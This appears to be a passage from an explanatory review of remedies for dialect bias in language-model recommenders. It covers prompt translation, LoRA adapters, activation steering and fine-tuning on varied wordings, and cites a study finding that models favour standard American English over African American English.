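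The available evidence comes from other tasks. Pan and colleagues cite research in which translating a question into standard English within the prompt still left significant performance gaps. This method leaves the original wording in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer, so passing on only the translation might work better. They also mention a proposal to train LoRAs, small add-ons to a model, to map hundreds of dialect structures to their standard equivalents.

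*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it studied, each with downloadable weights, favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features did. The paper compared several remedies and found *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs and needs no further training, more effective than instructions in the prompt or LoRA fine-tuning.

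That study measured which variety of English a model favours, and a model could become more accepting of a dialect but still recommend different restaurants to people who speak it. Editing a model's internal numbers can also backfire, as it did when Lu and colleagues tried it on film lists for women and men.

No one seems to have tested rewriting or dialect-aware training in a recommender yet. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning and prompt instructions as possible remedies but did not try any. The closest result comes from *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, in which training on several wordings of the same request made recommendations more accurate and more consistent across prompts. Adding dialect versions would be a small change to that method, provided that speakers of the dialects wrote or checked them.
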